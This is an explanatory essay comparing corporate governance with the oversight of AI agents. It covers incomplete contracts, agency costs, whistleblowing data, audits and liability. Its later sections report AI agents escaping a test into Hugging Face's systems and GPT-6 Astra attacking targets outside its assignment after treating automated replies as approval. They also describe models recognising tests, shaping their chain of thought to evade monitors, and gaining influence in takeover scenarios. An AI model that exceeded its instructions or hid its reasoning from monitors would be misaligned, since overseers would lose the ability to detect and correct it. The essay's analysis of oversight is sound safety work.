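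Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that contracts and rewards are incomplete for largely the same reasons. Nobody can foresee everything that might happen, and working out what to do in each case takes time and money. A contract can't usefully refer to something that no court could verify, and a reward can't include something that existing techniques can't teach. Sometimes people leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore regard a faulty reward as normal, not as a blunder that better designers would avoid.

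People still manage to rely on one another's promises. To explain how, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from earlier work on AI safety. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and receives a reward for each box. Later somebody puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker paid per box would walk around the vase, even though her contract has no clause about vases either.

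A worker takes care not to break a vase, even if her contract doesn't mention it, because the contract includes terms that nobody wrote down. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it or lose her job, other employers may hear about it, and she will probably feel ashamed. She can work this out on the spot from what she knows of law and custom. Her employer knows this, so he is willing to hire her with a short contract. The same rules protect her, since no court would expect her to finish the job if he locked her out of the room.

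The law explicitly addresses some gaps in a principal's instructions. Kolt considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which goods the agent may sell or how it may advertise them. The American Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of the case law, would require a human delegate given the same instruction to infer reasonably what the principal wants.

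Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI will need a similar ability to consult norms outside its reward. They don't think developers can just install a list of norms, because the right answer varies too much. It may be fine to break the vase if the boxes contain medical equipment for dying patients, unless those patients consider the vase sacred and believe breaking it would anger the gods.

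In 2018, the difficulty was to make a machine understand such things at all. Language models have since been trained on an enormous amount of text about law, manners and breakages, and a current model could easily say that the vase matters. That solves only half of the problem, because a model may know the norm as well as the worker does and still have no reason to follow it, whereas the worker has her wages, her reputation and her conscience. Sol cheated by breaking a task's explicit rules, so a gap in the contract did not cause the cheating.

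Contracts can also change with circumstances. If the original terms turn out badly, an employer can offer an employee something to accept new ones, whereas a developer can retrain a model without asking. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that developers might not keep this ability, because a sufficiently capable system pursuing its original reward would have a reason to prevent the change, or to withhold information that would prompt it. One possible remedy they mention is to build systems that are uncertain about what their principals want and therefore treat human corrections as useful information. The results supporting this remedy were mainly theoretical.

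### Hanson and Christiano on catastrophic delegation

Ordinary agency costs are a nuisance that people accept in return for the benefits of delegation. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2019 essay, *What Failure Looks Like*, that with AI they could end in catastrophe. His first scenario is gradual. Trial and error makes it easy to pursue anything measurable, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate, but it can't help that person work out whether they should. As AI improves, society gets much better at the first kind of task than at the second. Companies that once profited by serving people come to profit by manipulating customers and regulators, and people slowly lose their influence over where society is going.

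In the second scenario, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while that serves them, so they spread. Then a shock causes many of them to fail at once, and people can't recover control.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this doesn't fit what economists know about delegation. Delegates who can hide what they know or do may earn "agency rents", which are earnings above what it would take to hire them if the principal could see everything. Hanson finds it plausible that rents and other losses grow roughly in proportion to the work. If a delegate who produces £100,000 costs the principal £10,000 in these losses, one who produces £1 million might cost £100,000, and the principal would still be far better off. Hanson reads Christiano's scenario as requiring losses to grow so much faster than benefits that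 everyone ends up worse off than without AI.

Hanson lists factors that the literature has found make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy results, impatience, and delegates who are irreplaceable or can easily coordinate, but the list does not include intelligence. Economists usually assume that delegates are perfectly rational, which he treats as infinitely smart, and the losses in their models are still modest. He doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would do better with stupid ministers. He thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who claims AI is radically different.

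Christiano answered that the same models assume an infinitely smart principal. He argued that if the delegate can see implications that the principal can't, the effect should resemble that of hidden information, which Hanson agrees is harmful. Hanson replied that a few models do pair a limited principal with a rational delegate, and that the delegate doesn't earn huge rents in them.

Christiano also changed the example so that the young monarch's trouble begins when a neighbouring king acquires brilliant ministers. To keep up, the child has to hire equally brilliant ones and accept advice he can no longer understand, until he reigns only in name. Christiano worried less about people becoming poorer than about them losing their share of influence. If human wealth triples while AI systems come to own more than twice as much as people do, people are richer but own less than a third of the world's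 wealth. They then depend on property rights that the AI systems may not respect. Hanson thought this was an old worry about relative wealth rather than the new one about delegation that the essay had seemed to raise.

Phelps and Ranson offered some evidence in a comment on Hanson's post. In 2023 they put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two early OpenAI models, in charge of a simple online shopping task, and both models overrode their principal's objectives. This confirms that AI agents can come into conflict with their principals, but it can't show whether the losses grow faster than the benefits.

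In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the economic literature and consulted contract theorists to examine the dispute. They concluded that the literature neither supports nor refutes Christiano. His scenarios need AI systems to gain only ordinary rents, which the literature does predict. The disaster in those scenarios comes later, when the systems use what they have gained, and economists' models don't cover what a delegate does after being paid. For example, if an employee spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer, agency rents don't include that loss.

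They also considered the older scenario, associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which a single powerful AI does something terrible that its designers never imagined. This can't happen in nearly all the models, because the principal is assumed to know every action open to the delegate. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that a model without that assumption would be easy to write. A principal who wants less carbon dioxide, and doesn't know of a chemical reaction that would remove it and kill everyone, could end up paying the delegate to set off that reaction. The conclusion follows so directly that economists have had little reason to study it.

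Few papers study delegates who are far more capable than their principals. Carlier and Davidson found only two in which the principal is less rational than the delegate. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a shrewd company that exploits its customers' mistakes. Hanson is right that the literature has not found smarter delegates to be more dangerous, but with so little research, this is weak evidence that they aren't. The results also depend heavily on each model's details, so findings about salespeople and builders may not extend even to other human jobs.

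According to the literature, rents tend to rise as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor, which is likely to happen as people give AI agents more ambitious work. Competition tends to lower rents, because a principal who can choose among many similar delegates can pick the one who demands the least, and AI systems are easy to copy. But copying lowers rents only if the copies compete, and Hanson's own list includes delegates who coordinate.

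Most of the models also assume that someone can enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson accept that this assumption would fail if AI systems became too powerful for courts and police to restrain. They add that people would soon stop using AI if they found they could not enforce agreements with it. This is reassuring only if people notice the failure in time and are able to stop. Competition can prevent them from stopping, just as a monarch can't give up his brilliant ministers while his neighbour keeps his own.

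## Monitoring by boards, auditors and staff

Enforcing a contract requires finding out when someone has broken it. Companies rely on various people to do this, including directors, accountants and staff. Each sees different things, and when they fail, it is often because the information they needed never reached them.

### Who watches a firm

The board of directors appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and can dismiss managers. To use these powers well, it has to know what the managers are doing, and it learns most of that from the managers themselves. A board therefore works best when it has a second source, such as internal auditors who report to it directly. Wells Fargo's board could have abolished the bank's sales targets at any time, but the leaders of the division concerned played down to the board the problems the targets were causing.

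Below the board, a company builds routine checks, called internal controls, into its daily work. A shop compares the cash in the till with the till's record of sales, and a factory compares a count of its stock with its purchases. Nobody in particular has to be under suspicion for these checks to be made. They work when the two records come from independent sources, because a thief then has to falsify both.

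Separation of duties is an internal control that divides the steps a fraud would need among different people. One employee orders goods, a second confirms that they have arrived, and a third pays the supplier. None of them has to understand the whole business, since each only compares one document with another. But an employee who wants to pay an invented supplier needs two accomplices. If each of the three had a 5 per cent chance of agreeing to a fraud, and they decided independently, all three would agree only once in 8,000 cases. But if one manager can threaten all three with dismissal, their decisions are not independent, and the chance that they all go along may be not much lower than the chance that one of them does.

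An outside accounting firm examines a company's financial statements once a year. It can't check every transaction, so it tests a sample and looks for evidence from outside the company's control, such as a bank's confirmation of the company's account balance. An audit works when the auditor can get such evidence and is free to report what it shows. The second condition can be hard to meet because the company pays the auditor.

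Employees can refuse to take part in misconduct and can report it. They rarely have to investigate, because they come across the evidence while doing their jobs. A refusal removes only one person's contribution, which the company may be able to replace, but a report can reach somebody with the power to stop the whole scheme. At Volkswagen, internal objections changed nothing for years before an employee spoke in 2015 to regulators, who could act.

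### Who exposes fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) tried to find out who exposes corporate fraud. They began with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed against companies in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, then removed cases that courts had dismissed, that had settled for less than $3 million or that looked weak for other reasons. This left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. For each case they searched about 800 news articles to identify who had set off the events that exposed the fraud.

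The company itself disclosed the problem in roughly a third of the cases, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. People outside the company's formal governance, including ordinary employees, exposed the other 152 cases.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
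| Industry regulators | 13% |
| News media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

The auditors and the SEC, whose job is to look for false accounts, together exposed less than a fifth of these frauds. Employees, industry regulators and analysts exposed more, which Dyck and colleagues attribute partly to easier access to information. A nurse can learn in the course of her work that her hospital is billing for treatment nobody received, while an SEC official has to pick that hospital out of thousands of companies. When the researchers gave more weight to larger frauds, the advantage of inside information disappeared and the media's share rose to almost a quarter, perhaps because a big scandal does more for a journalist's career.

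Auditors have inside information too, but little reason to use it to expose fraud. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with annual auditor turnover of 5 per cent among large companies generally. The head of one of the four largest accounting firms said that an audit attests to the accuracy of financial statements "based on information that the company itself provides". Auditors' share of fraud exposures rose from 6 to 24 per cent after a new standard in October 2002 gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud, although the scandals of the time may also have made them more careful.

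Employees also respond to money. American law lets someone who reports a fraud against the government keep 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds there, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The employees in the sample who won such claims received $46.7 million on average.

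Most whistleblowers have no such prospect. In 45 per cent of cases the employee stayed anonymous, and of those who gave their names, 82 per cent alleged that they had lost their job or had their duties significantly changed because they spoke up. Many reported a fraud partly to avoid legal liability for it. Self-interest does not easily explain every case, and some employees probably acted from conscience, but the study did not measure motives.

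This evidence shows little about how well boards and internal controls work, because frauds that they prevent or stop early never lead to lawsuits. The cases are also allegations that companies settled without a verdict. If an employee secretly tipped off a journalist, the media would get the credit, so the true share for employees may be higher than 17 per cent.

### How much goes undetected

Counting exposed frauds can't show how many remain hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that number using the downfall of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and about a fifth of all large listed American companies. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who examined their books with unusual care, and journalists and short sellers looked for similar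 frauds.

The calculation starts from a simple relation:

share of companies committing fraud = share committing fraud and caught / probability that a fraud is caught

Researchers can observe only the first quantity on the right. But if Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, the extra frauds exposed among them show what ordinary scrutiny misses. For example, if investigators exposed old frauds at 6 per cent of Andersen's former clients and at 2 per cent of other companies, ordinary scrutiny would have caught at most a third of the frauds. The share could be lower because even the intense scrutiny probably missed some. The researchers counted only misconduct that began before the scandal, when no company could have known that the extra scrutiny was coming.

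Their best estimate is that ordinary scrutiny detects 33 per cent of frauds, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45 per cent. They conclude that about 10 per cent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The estimated detection rate varies with the definition of fraud, from 29 per cent (frauds that auditors exposed) to 52 per cent (misconduct that led to SEC enforcement). It also assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Earlier comparisons found that their accounts had been no less reliable, but if the assumption is wrong, the method overstates how much fraud goes undetected elsewhere.

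Imperfect monitoring can be worth its cost. Dyck and colleagues calculate that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron, would justify its annual compliance cost of $19.9 billion if it lowered the share of companies that start a fraud by one percentage point.

Corporate monitoring misses a great deal, and much of what it catches comes to light because of people inside the company. These people understand what they see, and they have careers, fears and consciences that their employer did not give them. An AI model contains no such people. A company that replaces a clerk with software may also lose someone who could have reported misconduct.

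### Ashby's law and the power to stop

Hillis's case against controlling a corporation rested on the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. A small example shows what the law implies. An overseer watches a system that can get into any of 1,000 situations, each of which needs its own response, but she has only 10 responses. However she assigns them, at least one has to serve for 100 situations or more. If the same response always leads to different outcomes in different situations, those 100 situations will produce 100 different outcomes, when she wanted only one. In general,

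number of possible outcomes ≥ number of situations / number of responses

She would need 1,000 responses to guarantee a single outcome, which is the version of the law that Hillis used. She couldn't manage with fewer by being clever, because the limit comes from counting.

But the result depends on the assumption that one response leads to different outcomes in different situations, and some of the most useful responses don't. If the overseer can switch the system off, all 1,000 situations can end with the system off, so she needs only one response and doesn't have to know which situation she is in. A board can likewise dismiss a chief executive without being able to run the company itself. Limits have a similar effect. A company that requires a director's signature on every payment above £10,000 caps what an employee acting alone can lose in a single payment, even through a scheme that nobody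 has thought of.

AI developers use such measures. In August 2026 OpenAI kept a significant number of its computing jobs on hold until they met stricter security requirements. It could do this without predicting what the models would have done in each job.

A halt can cover many situations with one response because it gives up on everything except safety. An overseer who also wants the system to do good work in all 1,000 situations must again meet Ashby's requirement. She also has to recognise when to stop the system, which may take a lot of information even though she has only two responses to choose between. A permanent limit avoids this problem because it always applies, but it restricts harmless actions as well as harmful ones. Stopping also has to be safe in every situation, and it isn't safe when an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records.

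An overseer can therefore keep a corporation or an AI agent within limits without directing everything it does, as long as the limits hold and someone learns in time that it needs to be stopped.

### Recording, replaying and testing an AI agent

Overseers of AI agents can get information about them that shareholders cannot get about a company. They can record every action an agent takes. They can put the same agent in the same situation again, or change one detail and see whether it behaves differently. They can also test it on thousands of tasks before giving it any real work.

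Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI uses such records. Software first looks for suspicious patterns in the numbers inside the model as it runs. Other models then read the agent's reasoning and tool use, and further agents can review the entire record to decide whether a person should step in. OpenAI applies this to all reinforcement learning of its most advanced models, to their evaluations and to its staff's use of its programming agent, Codex.

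OpenAI also tested the system on recorded activity from July 2026, when its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. In the replay, the new safeguards alerted OpenAI's security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. Wells Fargo could not have replayed the events of 2002 to test whether a new control would have caught the false accounts. But OpenAI already knew about the incident when it strengthened its monitoring, so the replay is weak evidence of how the system would handle unfamiliar failures. An incident that September is better evidence. A model in training reached the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

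Developers can test an AI model before release far more thoroughly than employers can test job applicants, and can then deploy exact copies of the model that did best. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from use inside the company. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

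### Too much to read, and reviewers that share mistakes

Kolt argues that monitoring may not work on AI agents, because nobody can interpret their decisions and they act at unprecedented speed and scale. If a company ran 500 agents and each took 2,000 actions a day, checking all million actions at 30 seconds each would occupy more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. About ten reviewers could check a random 1 per cent. They would have a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one instance of a harmful action that an agent repeated 100 times, but only a 1 per cent chance of seeing one that it took once. Financial auditors accept similar odds because a large fraud usually leaves traces in many transactions, whereas an AI agent can delete a database in a single action.

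Software can read all million actions and pass the suspicious ones to people. If it flags one in a thousand, a single reviewer can just about keep up. This answers Kolt's point about scale, at what OpenAI calls "significant compute cost". But the company then depends on the software not to miss suspicious actions.

Making the agent wait for approval, the remedy for speed, is a form of separation of duties and works only if the second party actually makes the decision. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports on a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in which Astra often asked for permission before attacking targets outside its assignment. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply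 was probably automated.

AI reviewers would be most useful if they made independent mistakes. If each reviewer misses 19 per cent of violations, fewer than 4 per cent would get past two independent reviewers, and fewer than 1 per cent would get past three. Two copies of the same model might still miss nearly 19 per cent, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A payments office has the same weakness if one manager can put pressure on everybody in it.

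According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), AISI tested a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by having it review records of a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19 per cent of the violations when it was given only the actions, and 51 per cent when it was also given GPT-6 Astra's full written reasoning. AISI warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, but that may not explain why the reviewer did worse with more information. The reviewer may have accepted a plausible excuse in the reasoning. OpenAI published neither an explanation nor the number of records. In other tests, however, reading a model's reasoning helped reviewers find problems they had missed in its actions.

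AI reviewers from a different developer should share fewer of the model's mistakes. But OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process its model's full reasoning, and AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A company that told its auditors which assistants they could employ would restrict them in a similar way.

### Behaviour under test

An inspection is less reliable if its subject can recognise it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect the emissions test, but an AI model may learn to recognise signs of a test without anyone intending it. Exame reports that OpenAI checked six models for written remarks that they might be in an evaluation. Depending on the model, such remarks appeared in 57 to 84 per cent of attempts at one test, and in 5 to 24 per cent of the real programming sessions that OpenAI examined.

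If a model suspects it is being tested, that doesn't show whether the suspicion changed its behaviour, or in which direction. It might take more care if it thinks someone is watching, or less if it thinks nothing is real. AISI named this uncertainty as the main limitation of its simulation. Astra carried out a complete attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in real use could be higher or lower, though it would almost certainly be lower with OpenAI's standard safeguards, some of which AISI had switched off for the test.

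GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed later in the autumn, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment but showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's published safety results, Zvi argues that equal scores therefore mean developers are losing ground. That follows if models behave better when they know they are being tested, which is plausible, but the scores alone can't establish it.

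### Reasoning that people can read

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An overseer who reads these steps, like one who reads an employee's private notes, could discover a bad intention before it causes harm. This helps only if the steps reflect what actually drives the model's behaviour.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always show what influenced its answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases on average and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 39 per cent. Two other researchers cited by Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. A model that leaves out a hint has therefore not necessarily invented a false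 account of its reasoning, although the models in another of Anthropic's experiments often did invent one.

For a time there was reason to think that models could not tailor their reasoning to mislead a reader. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that OpenAI measured how often models could follow instructions about what their chain of thought should contain. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model from March 2026, followed them in 0.3 per cent of cases when the reasoning was long, and OpenAI found this encouraging.

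That reassurance lasted about six months. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, on shorter stretches of reasoning, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in 1.7 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9 per cent. OpenAI acknowledged in September that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

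OpenAI noted that the findings came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors. It also found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text, and in other tests Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. A model can become better behaved and harder to read at the same time. But a monitor that can read less of a model's reasoning may also raise fewer flags, so evidence of good behaviour that depends on monitoring becomes weaker as the reasoning becomes less readable.

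The Stack reported that Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, called the trend deeply worrying because this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now". Zvi expects such monitoring to have little value soon in the cases that matter most, though he accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch some sabotage attempts.

Some of the decline comes from developers' choices about cost. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes an OpenAI study which found that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the steps, partly because of how developers design and train them and partly because shorter reasoning saves computing. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and the smaller model is easier to check but needs more computing power. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, the extra computing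 is a monitoring cost, and a developer with impatient customers may not want to pay it.

### Audits of AI developers

An AI model has no staff who might object, but the company that makes it does, and recent laws try to use them as a check. In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the act requires developers of the most advanced systems to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. The act also gives employees confidential ways to raise concerns and protects those who do.

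The Act's main new requirement is an annual audit by an independent third party, which earlier laws in California and New York don't require. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move beyond documents that developers write about themselves. The audits are required from January 2028 for developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. An earlier analysis of the bill, MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, says that auditors must judge whether the company follows its own safety framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. It traces this approach to financial and data privacy regulation.

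The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, takes the same approach. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

Both apply corporate control to the developer, not to the AI agent. An auditor can find out whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether the results reached the board and whether anybody had the authority to stop a release. These checks matter because people still decide how to train a model and when to release it. But a company could pass all of them and still release a model that behaves dangerously in a situation its tests did not cover. The audit affects the agent only through people at the company, who can't act on a fault that their technical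 monitoring misses.

Outside investigators also depend on what the company lets them see. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI allowed staff from METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to work in its offices for six days. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that METR based its report on the material it had access to.

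Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation. In October 2026 the company confirmed that it had dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, and Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety before its near-term interests. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, denies that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns. The public statements don't establish who is right.

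The researchers also feared that how OpenAI had talked about their dismissal would discourage colleagues from speaking up. The Illinois Act's protections are meant to reduce such fears, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that similar protections for employees in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act affected who exposed fraud. Offering people a share of the recovered money apparently did have an effect.

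## Legal liability, identity and dissolution

Directors, auditors and employees watch a company from inside or at its invitation. The law restrains a company from outside, whether or not the company agrees, mainly by treating it as a person.

### How law reaches a company

Lawyers call a corporation a legal person because it can own property and go to court in its own name. The status does not depend on whether the corporation is conscious. It is useful because it gives victims somebody to sue. If a bank opens false accounts in a customer's name, the bank itself owes her compensation, so she does not need to find out which employee did it. Because the bank has its own property, a court can take some of it to compensate her.

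When the law holds only individuals responsible, it can leave what List calls a responsibility gap. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, yet nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm. A single person who had done what the company did would have been responsible. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible could have closed the gap.

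Fines are the most common penalty, but a state can also prosecute officers personally or withdraw the licence that a bank or an airline needs to operate. Losing a licence may cost the firm more than any fine. In the extreme, the state can dissolve the company, in which case officials sell its property, pay its creditors and strike its name off the register. Rivals also provide some restraint by complaining to regulators about false advertising, suing over stolen designs and taking the customers of a firm that has lost its licence.

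### When a penalty deters

The threat of a penalty deters somebody who cares only about money if

chance of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose a firm can make £10 million by breaking the law and has a one-in-three chance of getting caught, which is about the rate that Dyck and colleagues estimated for corporate fraud. A £10 million penalty would cost it £3.3 million on average, so the firm would still expect to profit. The penalty would have to exceed £30 million for the firm to expect a loss.

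But a court can't collect £30 million from a firm that owns £5 million. The firm's expected loss is at most £1.7 million, and a heavier fine would not raise it. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof". If the firm still has the proceeds of the crime, the court can take £15 million, but the expected loss is then only £5 million, half the gain. For a firm that starts with assets A and keeps a gain G, the condition becomes

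chance of detection × (A + G) > G

With a one-in-three chance of detection, the firm would need more than £20 million of its own before the threat of a penalty could deter it. Limited liability weakens deterrence further, because shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. If the firm has already paid them the £10 million as a dividend, it may have little left for a court to take.

A state can respond by requiring firms to hold more capital or buy insurance, or by catching more offenders. The firm with £15 million at stake would obey the law if the chance of detection rose above two in three. The state can also threaten the people who run the firm with prison, a penalty that doesn't depend on how much money the firm has. In 2017 an American court sentenced Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen manager, to seven years for his part in the emissions fraud.

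The calculation works only if whoever decides on the offence also bears the penalty. Wells Fargo's false accounts earned it millions of dollars and cost it billions, a loss large enough in theory to deter the bank. But the bankers who opened the accounts were thinking about that week's sales figures, and shareholders bore the loss years later.

### What an AI agent lacks

An AI agent normally owns nothing, so it has nothing to pay a fine with. It has no fixed location, since a single conversation with a model may run on chips in several countries. It also has no officers to jail. A court could jail people at the company that built or used it, but they may have taken all reasonable care.

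An AI agent also has no clear boundaries, which is the least familiar difficulty. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a fictional case set in 2030, in which a householder lets an AI agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults models made by other companies and sends small, cheap agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI contacts the householder because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. It isn't obvious whether the case involves one AI agent, 18 or several dozen, and who is to blame depends on how they are counted.

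For now, courts mostly hold the people and companies behind an AI agent responsible for what it does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The paper also reports that California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

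This approach needs a way to trace each action to somebody. According to Blycha and colleagues, the technical standards agents now use to communicate can establish that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that permission was validly granted. Kolt doubts that conventional enforcement will work on AI agents, for the same reasons he doubts monitoring will. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and to settle who is liable.

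Legal penalties can deter harm by AI agents even though the agents act much faster than courts. A penalty deters because somebody expects it, and an owner can expect it before switching the agent on, even if the trial may not begin until a year after the agent acts. Speed matters much more when a court is trying to stop harm in progress, because an attack that takes an hour will be over before anyone can obtain an injunction that takes two days.

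### List's conditions for high-stakes use

List thinks AI systems might one day bear responsibility themselves, as companies do. In his view, any entity that bears responsibility must be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and act on those judgements, have the information it needs to make them, and control what it does. A hurricane fails all three conditions, and a dog fails at least the first. A company can meet them if it has procedures for weighing moral reasons and acting on the result, such as an ethics committee with real authority.

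He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system meets these conditions or its legal representatives take full responsibility for it. Assets, guarantees or insurance should back either arrangement. Otherwise, a company could hand risky decisions to a machine and then plead that "the algorithm did it".

List writes that engineers could build a system that makes moral decisions by programming it with moral rules or by training it on many examples of good decisions. Programmed rules make the system's behaviour easier to verify, but nobody has managed to write down morality completely. Training may capture human judgement better, but the resulting behaviour is harder to check in advance. List also supports fitting AI systems with the equivalent of a flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision after an accident. Where engineers cannot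 build a responsible machine, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm even if nobody was careless.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List's paper, rejects both halves of this proposal. It argues that requiring AI to be moral is too demanding. A medical program that makes fewer mistakes than doctors would save lives even if it had no grasp of right and wrong, and regulators could test it and withdraw it if it performed badly. The comment also argues that strict liability is unfair because it makes someone pay who, by assumption, was not fully responsible. A board controls its company, but often nobody controls a program that keeps changing after it is sold. The programmer has lost contact with it, and the hospital that bought it can't detect every change. A no-fault insurance scheme could compensate patients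 without making anyone liable.

The medical example counts against a general ban. If a program's task is narrow and its results are easy to measure, good test results are a better reason to allow it than a capacity for moral reasoning. The objection to strict liability is weaker, because strict liability determines who pays and need not imply that the payer did wrong. A developer may be unable to predict how its program will change, but it chose to sell a program that changes. Blycha and colleagues make a similar point about foresight. Courts ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm that occurred, even if the defendant could not foresee exactly how it would happen. Several published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions.

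No-fault insurance would compensate victims, but if every developer paid the same premium, a developer would save money by taking fewer precautions. If premiums rose with each developer's record of harm, the scheme would give developers much the same incentive to be careful as strict liability, which List expects owners to insure against anyway.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues think holding people liable for what AI agents do is necessary but will not be enough. They distinguish two kinds of identity that the law has to establish. "Thin identity" links an AI's action to a person or company, much as banks have to know whose money they are moving. "Thick identity" picks out the AI agent itself, as a lasting unit with a coherent set of goals.

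They argue for the second by comparison with the retailer Walmart. If a Walmart employee went on a killing spree and the law could punish only the company, the punishment would miss the one person who knew of the plan and could have prevented it simply by not carrying it out. As AI agents make more decisions that nobody reviews, their owners will more often be in Walmart's position. A penalty on the agent might work where a penalty on the owner can't, but only if it falls on the right agent.

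To show how this can go wrong, Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not restrain Betty. If both are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty all her own property before a court can seize it. The law has to treat the sisters as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. Copies of an AI model could be related in either way, depending on their instructions and the goals they learned in training.

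Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal form, the "algorithmic corporation" or "A-corp", which identifiable people would own and AI systems would run. Like an ordinary company, it would be a legal person that could own property and make contracts. An AI manager would hold a secret digital key, and only actions signed with that key, or with a more limited permission derived from it, would count as the A-corp's. For example, the manager could let one agent inspect a network without changing it and let another spend up to $100. A public register would let a bank or shop check each permission in a fraction of a second.

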